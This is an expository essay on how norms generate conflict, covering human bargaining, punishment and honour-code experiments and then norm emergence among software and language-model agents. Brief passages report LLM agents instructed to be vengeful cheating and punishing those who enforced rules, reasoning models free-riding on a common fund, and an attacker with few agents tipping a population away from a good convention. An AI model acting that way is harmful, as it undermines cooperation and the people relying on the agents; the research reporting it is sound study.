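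### Two fair ways to divide the same money

In *The Cement of Society* (1989), Elster described how norms can produce conflict in wage bargaining. One union insists on equal pay for equal work, while another insists on equal pay for everybody, whatever their work. Each norm favours a different group of workers. A union that only wanted more money might compromise, but people who believe they are defending justice find it harder to give way, so the talks can reach an impasse.

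In *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012) studied a similar clash in the laboratory. They compared an equality norm, under which two people split their joint earnings equally, with an equity norm, under which each person's share is proportional to their contribution. They also distinguished the content of a norm from people's commitment to it. Two people may agree that equal shares are fair and still quarrel because one thinks 45% is close enough.

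In their model, a person considers a share *N* fair and values any smaller share *x* at *x* − *k*(*N* − *x*), where *k* is her commitment to the norm. She would rather get nothing than a share below *kN*/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 4, for example, she will refuse anything less than 80% of the share she considers fair.

For example, two people with that level of commitment have €20 to divide. The proposer, who suggests the split, earned €16 of it, and the responder, who can accept or refuse, earned €4. They can agree only if the smallest amounts they would accept add up to no more than €20.

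| Norms they hold | Least the proposer will take | Least the responder will take | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both equity** | €12.80 | €3.20 | €16.00 |
| **Both equality** | €8.00 | €8.00 | €16.00 |
| **Proposer equity, responder equality** | €12.80 | €8.00 | €20.80 |
| **Proposer equality, responder equity** | €8.00 | €3.20 | €11.20 |

People who share a norm can always make a deal, because their fair shares add up to exactly the whole amount and each would settle for a little less than his share. People with different norms cannot agree if each holds the norm that favours himself and both are strongly committed to it. If both had a commitment of 2 instead of 4, they would settle for two thirds of their fair shares and could agree in every row. They can also agree, with money left over, if each holds the norm that favours the other.

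Winter and his co-authors sent 92 students at the University of Leipzig a seven-page text about the Palace of Westminster. Five days later, each student answered 20 questions about the text and earned €1 for every correct answer. The researchers then paired the students and combined each pair's earnings. One student proposed how to divide the money, and if the other refused, both got nothing. Before learning who would propose, every student stated what they would offer, and the least they would accept, for each amount their partner might have earned. The researchers could tell from these answers which norm a student followed.

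| Type of student | As proposer | As responder |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality** | 54% | 52% |
| **Equity** | 39% | 25% |
| **Selfish** | 3% | 20% |
| **Whichever norm pays better** | 3% | 3% |

Hardly anyone switched to whichever norm paid better, so most of these disagreements were probably sincere. That may have made them harder to settle.

The researchers then simulated what would have happened if every student who followed one of the two norms had met every other. Responders refused 39% of offers from proposers who held a different norm and 32% of offers from proposers who held the same one. The whole gap came from proposers who believed in equality. Their offers were refused 44% of the time by responders who believed in equity and 31% of the time by responders who believed in equality. When the proposer believed in equity, the refusal rate was about 35% whichever norm the responder held.

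Disagreement about the norm made conflict only slightly more likely, and nearly a third of the offers failed even when both people had the same idea of fairness. The model predicts that such people can always agree, but it assumes that each knows how committed the other is, which the students had to guess. The averages also include many pairs in which each person's norm favoured the other, and those pairs had no reason to fight. The gap between the students' earnings mattered more. The estimated chance of a refusal was about 25% when both had earned similar amounts and 55% when one had earned almost everything.

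A refusal left both students with nothing. If they had shared either norm, both would have received some money, except that equity gives nothing to a student who answered no questions correctly. Having the same norm therefore mattered more for the students' earnings than which norm it was.

### When punishment starts a feud

Disagreement about fairness can do more damage when people can punish one another, because each side may see the other's punishment as an attack. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) tested this in *Normative conflict and feuds* with a game in which group members contribute to a common fund that benefits some of them more than others.

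A calculation shows why such a group might disagree. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each, and every token in the fund pays 0.5 to each of two members and 0.3 to each of the other two. If everyone contributes everything, the first two earn 40 tokens each and the others earn 24. The two who benefit less might think it fair to contribute just enough for everyone to earn the same. If the other two contribute everything, that means contributing about 8.6 tokens each, which leaves all four with about 28.6. These two are free riders if the rule is that everyone should contribute equally, but they have done their share if the rule is that everyone should earn equally.

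In the experiment, punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud when several rules were plausible in this way. The losses from feuding cancelled out the gains from greater cooperation.

Other experiments with unequal groups suggest the same. *Endowment heterogeneity and peer punishment in a public good experiment* found that the opportunity to punish raised contributions when everyone started with the same amount but not when some started with more. Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2015), in *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, found that concern for equality can prevent unequal groups from earning as much as they could. In the example above, the four earn 128 tokens in total if everyone contributes everything but only about 114 if they equalise their earnings, so someone who cares about equality has a reason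 not to contribute everything.

People also retaliate when they are all in the same position and the fair contribution seems obvious. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025), 336 students at the University of York played a contribution game for 15 rounds. Some played individually and others in teams of three that discussed each decision in an online chat. In half the groups, players could spend 1 point to take 3 from someone else, and anyone who lost points this way could then strike back at the same rate.

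Players mostly directed their first punishments at low contributors. Those who had contributed less than the group average lost 1.8 points on average, and the rest lost 0.4. But the retaliation was indiscriminate. Players who had punished low contributors lost 1.9 points to it, and those who had punished the others lost 2.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the chats, retaliation was linked to emotion more than to strategy. When retaliation was possible, punishment did not significantly raise contributions or earnings for individuals or teams.

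Bystanders do not necessarily side with the punisher either. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) found that bystanders judged punishment by a norm of full contribution, but also favoured retaliation when the punishment was harsh. A metanorm can therefore protect someone who retaliates as well as someone who enforces the rule. If onlookers approve of both, they may see each attack in a feud as justified.

### Punishing the people who cooperate

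Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* that groups in different parts of the world use punishment very differently. They ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common fund. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. In one version, players could also anonymously pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another member.

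In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which is called antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat and Athens, where players punished generous members about as heavily as free riders.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **Copenhagen** | 11.5 | 17.7 |
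| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Samara** | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Riyadh** | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The opportunity to punish raised contributions in 11 of the cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common (a correlation of −0.90).

Punishing is also expensive, because each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the person punished. Each extra token in the fund adds only 0.6 to the group's earnings, so a point has to bring in nearly 7 extra tokens to offset its cost. In Boston, the four members together contributed about 35 tokens more per round than they did without punishment, which would offset about five punishment points, while in Athens every point was a net loss for the group.

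Herrmann and his colleagues think revenge explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players could not see who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. In seven of the cities, players who had lost points in one round clearly punished high contributors more in the next round. Some players may also have resented people who made them look stingy, or have wanted everyone to behave alike.

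Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Students who do not think free riding is wrong may see punishment for it as mere aggression. However, countries with a weak rule of law differ from others in many ways, and antisocial punishment also varied with how individualistic a society was. Sixteen groups of students are too few to separate these influences.

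### Codes of honour

The students who took revenge broke no rule, but as far as we know no rule required it. Under a code of honour, revenge is a duty. A gentleman who ignored a challenge to a duel lost his standing, and in a vendetta the duty could pass from a murdered man to his relatives.

Defenders of such codes usually argue that they deter attacks. *Honour, Competition and Cooperation across 13 Societies* (Jin, Romano and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory that they arise in harsh, competitive places where status is insecure and institutions are weak. Without police, a herdsman whose cattle are stolen can only go after the thief himself. That is dangerous and may not get the cattle back, so a cautious man would let the theft go, and thieves would know it. But if letting it go would disgrace him, thieves have reason to believe he will retaliate, and he may never have to.

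Elster replies that the code may help a man who deals with people who do not follow it, but when two people who follow it meet, both may do worse than if neither did. For example, two families of herders could each raid the other five times in ten years, gaining 2 from each raid while the victims lose 4. Nobody deliberately raids a family that follows the code. But if both families follow it, one misunderstanding in those ten years grows into a feud in which each loses 15. The first family's result comes first in each cell.

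| | Other family follows the code | Other family does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the code** | −15, −15 | +10, −20 |
| **Does not follow it** | −20, +10 | −10, −10 |

The two families face a prisoner's dilemma in which following the honour code is equivalent to defecting. Each family does better by following the code whatever the other does, but when both follow it, each loses 15 instead of the 10 it would have lost to ordinary raiding.

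The result depends on how much families lose in a feud. If each lost only 5, the code would leave both better off than raiding, and its defenders would be right. If each lost 25, a family facing vengeful neighbours would do better to put up with the raids. This may be why some honour codes include ways of limiting the damage. A duel has rules and is supposed to end the quarrel, whereas a vendetta can go on for generations. But duellists also fought over insults that would otherwise have harmed only their reputation among other gentlemen who believed in duelling, and the deterrence defence is much weaker in those cases.

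Deterrence gives a man a reason to take revenge, but it does not explain why others insist that he must. In *The Emergence of Revenge Social Norms*, Szekely, Andrighetto and colleagues (2025) argue that outsiders judge a family or tribe as a whole. If one brother lets an insult pass, thieves may conclude that all the brothers are weak, so the others pressure him to retaliate because his restraint harms them. In an experiment with 1,090 participants, people took revenge more when they could earn a reputation by it and when they had more to lose, but these conditions did little to make revenge a social norm. Norms were stronger when group members shared a reputation, provided that they managed to cooperate to make it intimidating.

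An instrumental theorist would predict this, because the norm limits an externality among the brothers. The brothers are both the norm's targets and its beneficiaries, but the people they attack are neither, so the theory gives little reason to expect the norm to protect them.

Concern for honour can go with more cooperation as well as more conflict. Jin and colleagues had 3,371 people in 13 societies play two games with strangers from their own society. In one, players could spend money to try to seize their opponent's, and whatever they spent was lost. In the other, two players could contribute to a joint project that paid off only if their combined contributions were large enough. People who thought that honour mattered more to others in their society competed harder in the first game but also contributed more in the second.

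The pattern was different for people's own values. Those who cared about defending their family's reputation made more effort to coordinate with their partner, while those who valued self-promotion and retaliation made less. All the links between honour and competition were weak. The games also involved no insults, so they are better evidence of how people in honour cultures treat strangers in general than of what happens after an offence.

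### One norm, rival claims

People can also fight over a norm they all profess to accept. A chapter by Hechter and Elizabeth Borland examines national self-determination, the norm that citizens have the right to choose their own government and determine their collective identity. According to Hechter and Opp's summary, the chapter traces the norm from the American and French Revolutions through the break-up of the Austro-Hungarian, Ottoman and Soviet empires and of the British, French and Portuguese colonies. The norm appears in the Charter of the United Nations. Yet when Hechter and Opp wrote in 2001, conflicts over secession accounted for much of the world's political violence.

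The norm of self-determination does not specify who counts as a people. Imagine a province of 5 million in a country of 50 million. Most of the province wants independence, most of the country opposes it, and a district of 1 million inside the province wants to stay in the country. The country, the province and the district can each appeal to self-determination, and each would win a vote held within its own borders. Better information about what people want would not settle the dispute, because everybody may already know how all three votes would turn out.

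Hechter and Borland found that governments had mostly applied the norm of national self-determination to overseas colonies and seldom to national minorities within a state. They argue that the norm's ambiguity lets the most powerful states use it for their own purposes. A government can support secession in a rival's territory and oppose it at home, citing a principle both times. Some scholars explain the spread of such norms by a growing worldwide belief in their legitimacy, but then we might expect governments to apply them more evenly.

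It is harder to tell how much of the fighting the norm causes. A province with oil might want to leave even without a norm of self-determination. But the norm lets its leaders ask foreign governments for help in claiming a right rather than in keeping the oil. If that makes them expect more support than they will get, they may start a war they would otherwise have avoided.

### What decides the balance?

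Agreement on the rule helps, but retaliation can still ruin a group whose members agree. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) studied a contribution game in which players' earnings from one round became what they could contribute in the next, so early losses were hard to recover from. Only a few groups cooperated for long. In those groups, players punished cautiously and the people they punished did not retaliate.

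Restraint of this kind is easier when the person punished can't retaliate. A villager angry at a neighbour for fining him can burn the neighbour's barn, but he can't do much to a court. A court can also end a dispute between families that neither would end on its own, since each believes the other struck last.

A group without a court may get some of the same benefit by making punishment public. *In Broad Daylight* (Kamei and Putterman, 2015) found that letting people punish others for how they had punished increased cooperation and earnings when everyone knew the full history of who had punished whom, anyone could punish anyone else, and the number of opportunities to punish was roughly in line with the number of opportunities to contribute. In the York experiment, by contrast, only the people who had just lost points could strike back, and players received new labels every round. The rest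 of the group could not defend someone who had punished a free rider or restrain someone who had retaliated.

Herrmann and his colleagues infer from their results that courts and informal punishment work better together. This seems to conflict with Horne's finding that people punish less themselves when a strong legal system does it for them, but both could be true. Good courts may make confrontations between people less frequent and also less likely to lead to revenge. But the courts have to be trustworthy. If people expect a judge to favour his relatives, they may see his verdict as another attack by that family.

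Some scholars think people can do without a state more often than this suggests. *Cooperation and Conflict* argues that researchers have greatly exaggerated how often groups fight when nobody formally enforces agreements between them, and have overlooked how often they deal with one another peacefully. The records may well be biased in this way, since chroniclers record massacres but usually not uneventful market days. But peaceful trade between two groups does not show that their norms kept the peace. They may have kept it because both were making money, and an observer could find out only by watching what happened when one of them was cheated.

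## Do populations of AI agents settle on beneficial norms?

Researchers can restart the same population of software agents, programs that make their own decisions, hundreds of times to see whether it could have settled on a better norm, which they can't do with a village. They also have a practical reason to study how agents form norms. Designers of multi-agent systems, in which many such programs interact, often write the rules in advance. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019) point out in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* that this can work if the system never changes and its designers fully understand it. Otherwise, they may have to redesign every agent whenever they need a new rule, even in a system that can't stop running. Agents that develop norms among themselves could adapt without being redesigned.

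But such norms may be harmful, so *Engineering the emergence of norms*, by Haynes, Luck and colleagues, divides the designer's task into three steps: detecting a pattern of behaviour that may become a norm, evaluating whether it benefits the agents and the system, and then encouraging or discouraging it.

Researchers usually test whether a norm has emerged by checking whether a large share of the agents choose the same action. *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) likewise requires a significant percentage of agents to follow the norm consistently. These tests measure agreement but not benefit. In the A/B game, a population in which everyone chooses B would pass, although each member gets 3 and could have had 4. A population in which 80% choose A would fail a test that required 90% agreement, although its members would average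 3.16, more than they would get if everyone chose B.

### Cars that learn who should stop

One way to get beneficial norms is to make agents consider other agents' losses. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) tried this with an early framework called Cha, in a simulated crossroads without traffic lights. When two cars are about to enter the same square, each either goes or stops. If stopping means waiting for one tick, the simulation's unit of time, the payoffs are as follows.

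| | Other car goes | Other car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −6, −6 | 5, −1 |
| **Stop** | −1, 5 | −1, −1 |

The loss from stopping grows with the wait, and after six ticks it equals the loss from a crash. Cars try both actions at first and gradually favour the one that has had better results. Cars leaving the crossroads pass on what they have learned to new cars travelling in the same direction.

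With equal traffic on both roads, the north-south cars learned to go first in 508 of 1,000 runs, and the east-west cars did in the other 492. When the north-south road had 30% more traffic, its cars learned to go and the others to stop, which kept the average delay lower than the opposite norm would have. When the traffic volumes were then swapped, the norm reversed about 6,000 ticks later. These cars respond only to payoffs and have no traditions, so their norms can adjust far faster than human norms.

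Under this norm, only cars on the quieter road have to wait. To spread the waiting more fairly, Mashayekhi and his co-authors added a penalty called guilt. A car incurs it by going first when the other car's losses from waiting exceed its own by more than 4. For example, a four-tick wait counts as a loss of about 4.6, so a car that has not waited incurs a penalty of about 0.3 if it goes first. These penalties add up until the car learns to give way.

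Guilt reduced delays only slightly. Without it, 650 cars had the longest delay, six ticks. Adding guilt cut the delay to five ticks or fewer for 225 of them. But the system as a whole did well. Cars took 20 ticks on average to get through, compared with 24.5 under traffic lights that respond to approaching cars, and the fastest possible time was 19.

Cha's cars share accurate information about their losses with one another. A car that could exaggerate its wait would have an incentive to do so. The designers also knew what a good outcome was, since everyone at a crossroads wants to avoid crashes and long waits. It would be harder to choose payoffs for agents that negotiate wages or divide a harvest.

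### Pointless rules and the enforcement of useful ones

Drivers at a crossroads don't need police to enforce the norm, because a driver who breaks it is likely to crash. Many other norms work only if somebody punishes violators, and newcomers have to find out whether anybody will. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argued that harmless, pointless rules can help newcomers find this out, and called a rule "silly" if nobody else gains directly when a person follows it.

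One example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people of Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. His feathers hurt nobody, but the mockery shows that the Awá notice when someone breaks a rule and are willing to act.

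In the model, members of a group meet in pairs, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule, with one member as the potential victim. He obeys only if the other member, the bystander, is a punisher, someone who punishes rule-breaking. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, she gains or loses nothing either way. Members do not know how many of the others are punishers. If we ignore the small loss from being a punisher, a member benefits from staying in the group only if more than half of the others are punishers.

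Suppose 70% of the group are punishers, but a rumour has led one member to estimate the share at only a third, as if she had met two punishers and four non-punishers. One encounter involving an important rule can raise her estimate to at most 3/7 (43%), still too low for her to stay. But if there are nine encounters involving silly rules for every one involving an important rule, she sees ten bystanders in the same time and risks a loss in only one encounter. If seven of the ten are punishers, her estimate rises to 9/16 (56%), and she stays.

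In simulations with groups of 100, those with many silly rules kept more of their members after a false alarm like this one, as long as the rules took little from punishers' payoffs. These groups also broke up faster when there really were too few punishers, so members didn't stay in a group that could no longer protect them. But when punishers lost 0.02 in every encounter, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed. There were 19 encounters involving silly rules for every important one, so punishers lost a total of 0.4 for each encounter in which anyone could gain 1.

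The argument assumes that the same people enforce both kinds of rule, much as Axelrod did with vengefulness. If neighbours mocked odd feathers but ignored theft, the mockery would give newcomers false confidence. Even if the argument is right, it explains only why a group might have some pointless rules. It does not explain why the Awá insist on dark feathers, since any visible rule that takes little effort would work equally well.

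*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a pointless rule helps agents learn to punish. The agents learned from scratch, by trial and error, which actions brought rewards. Groups of eight moved around a grid eating berries, which came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then an agent had eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

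The researchers compared three versions of the game:

- In one version, there were no rules about berries.
- In another, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others, and whoever punished it gained 15 points, while the offender lost 35.
- In the third, eating a certain harmless berry was also taboo, with the same consequences.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With two taboos, they spent less time poisoned than with one. The groups with two taboos seem to have learned to punish accurately because they had more offenders to practise on. Once they had learned, they did not go back to punishing the innocent, as some groups with one taboo did.

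The pointless taboo raised the group's total score only in the middle stages of learning. Each correct punishment lowered the total by 20 points, while poison took 3 points from each berry. Punishing therefore helped the group only if it kept agents from eating about seven berries while poisoned. By the end, the agents with only one taboo had partly caught up, and the pointless taboo no longer gave a clear advantage.

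The experimenters also avoided the second-order free-rider problem by rewarding punishers, and they supplied the rules themselves. The experiment therefore shows how agents can learn to enforce a norm, but not how they would arrive at a good one. A version published in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, makes the same general argument that pointless rules can improve a group's welfare indirectly.

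Researchers have since turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether these models can work out which norms a group enforces. A newcomer agent, run by a small model, tried to answer difficult exam questions. Two other agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a norm that nobody had told it about, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they replied "No response."

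Newcomers did better on the questions when the others helped, so they had a good reason to learn the norm. But they mostly failed to learn it when they had only a record of the last ten debates, even with a much stronger model. A component that inferred the norm and edited newcomers' answers helped, though how much depended on the norm and the model.

The researchers then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these along with the norm. To give copying a downside, they limited answers to 200 words and chose habits that took many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Young children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but the newcomers kept copying and often ran out of room for the answer or the norm. With the model that had previously done best, accuracy and norm-following each fell by more than half.

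Newcomers who copy everything are a problem for the idea that pointless rules help newcomers, because a newcomer has to distinguish what the group enforces from what its members happen to do. If many did so, one member's habit could spread, and later arrivals would find it even harder to tell which behaviour mattered.

### Language models agree on a letter

Language models are much better at settling on a shared choice when they can see whether each attempt has worked. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapted the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli had run with people. In the main version, 24 copies of the same model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, including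 what its partners had chosen. The instructions described a game between two players and did not mention a wider population.

The researchers used four models that newer ones have since surpassed: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Populations of each model reached agreement, and all but the Llama 2 populations did so by about round 15. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds, and so did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

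Every letter earned the same reward, so no convention was better than another, but populations still favored some letters. When the choice was between Q and M, agents with no memory of earlier rounds picked each about half the time. Yet all 40 Llama 3 populations and all 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on M, as did 36 of 40 for Llama 2 and 26 of 40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The bias came from how agents responded to their experience. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, a Llama 3.1 agent played M 85% of the time in the next round. An agent with the opposite history played Q only 45% of the time. By the third round, M made up 56% of all choices. Agents then met M more often, which gave them more reason to play it. Testing the agents individually before they interacted would have missed this bias.

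To test how stable the conventions were, the researchers added agents that always played the other letter. This table shows how many of these agents it took to convert the whole population.

| Model | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2** | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| **Llama 3** | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| **Llama 3.1** | 10 of 24 | None |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

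In the comparable experiment with people, the tipping point was about a quarter of the group. Among these models, it ranged from zero to two thirds. It was zero for Llama 3.1 populations because they abandoned Q without any pressure. A convention's stability therefore depended heavily on a bias unrelated to the convention's value to the agents. If Q's payoff had been slightly higher than M's, the bias might still have led some populations to M, but this experiment did not test that.

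Which convention a population settles on also depends on the available alternatives. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that promoting an intermediate convention for a while can help a small minority bring about a change that it could not achieve directly, but if the timing is wrong, the population can get stuck on the intermediate one. The paper compares this to a study of female genital cutting in Somalia, which considered whether a milder practice could help end a more harmful one or would itself become entrenched. The same tactic might let an attacker with only a few agents move a population away from a good convention.

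### Punishment can make language models cooperate less

In the naming game, both players lose points when they fail to match, so nobody has to enforce agreement. By contrast, many human groups contribute more in the common-fund game when players can punish one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared groups of language models with human results in this game and other classic experiments.

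Eight of the eleven models started by contributing about as much as people do. But when nobody could punish, their contributions did not fall from round to round as people's typically do. The opportunity to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. Models that punished more tended to lower their contributions more (a correlation of −0.84), while contributions stayed the same in the two that never punished.

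The correlation doesn't prove that punishment caused all of the fall, since low contributions may also have provoked more punishment. The two models that never punished are weak evidence, because an option that nobody uses is unlikely to change much. But the comparison between versions with and without punishment suggests that these agents respond to it differently from most people.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that the opportunity to punish slightly lowered the agents' contributions. In the human studies it cites, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. The agents may have contributed less partly because high contributors tended to be punished more, as in the cities where Herrmann and his colleagues found a lot of antisocial punishment. A model with 32 billion parameters punished low contributors instead, but one such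 result cannot show that larger models punish better. The word "punishment" did not cause the drop, because contributions were no lower than when the researchers called it a "deduction".

Other experiments suggest that the effect of punishment depends on the model and its instructions. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes one by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents decided how much to give one another over twelve rounds. Each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence. After each game, the more successful half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their strategies. When agents could punish, Claude models did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini models punished so much that they lost resources.

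In another experiment, Horiguchi and colleagues told agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all of them cheated, and a metanorm protected this harmful norm. Agents punished anyone who punished cheating, apparently because they saw the punishment as disruptive.

Greater reasoning ability does not guarantee cooperation either. *In Search of Machine Normativity* also cites a study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which models that reason at length before answering contributed far less to a common fund than some models that do not. An agent that works out the payoffs carefully will find that it gains by letting others contribute. So designers cannot count on agents to cooperate just because the agents are more capable or can punish one another.

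### Can language models tell us about people?

When language models behave like people, they may be repeating material from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed 14 models the rules of the naming game used by Flint Ashery and colleagues. They asked each model ten times whether the rules reminded it of anything, what to do after a successful match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was best. They predicted general agreement less reliably, though many did so. Because descriptions of such games are common in the models' training data, Barrie and Törnberg argue that the agents could be reproducing known results.

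In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models thought they were playing against a single partner. An agent that stuck to its first successful letter would do well with one partner, but in a population, different pairs would settle on different letters. To reach general agreement, agents had to keep adjusting to the partners they met. Textbook knowledge also would not lead Llama 3.1 to abandon an established letter without outside pressure.

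The reply is convincing about what happened in these populations, because it is hard to see how a model could have learned from its training data that 24 copies of itself would prefer M to Q. But it does not show that the populations are good stand-ins for people. If a model has learned from its training data that groups tend to reach agreement, its agents may agree for that reason, whereas people in a similar experiment may agree because of what they experience in the game.

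This matters little to someone who wants to know how AI agents will behave, because if trading programs settle on a wasteful rule, their owners lose money whether the programs learned it from books or from one another. But it matters a great deal to a sociologist who wants to replace human participants with cheaper artificial ones. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* suggests using societies of AI agents to form hypotheses about how an interaction begins, but not to predict how it will develop or what effect an institution will have.

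Researchers can reduce the problem by using situations that cannot be in the models' training data. Wynn and her colleagues invented words for this reason, and their newcomers had trouble learning the norms. But working out a hidden rule is harder than matching a partner's letter, so this result does not show that the earlier agreement came from memory. A better test would be a new coordination game that people and models both play for the first time.

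Exposure to research can affect how people behave too. Barrie and Törnberg mention evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. But an experimenter can recruit people who have never studied economics, while it is very hard to find a capable language model that wasn't trained on text about coordination games.
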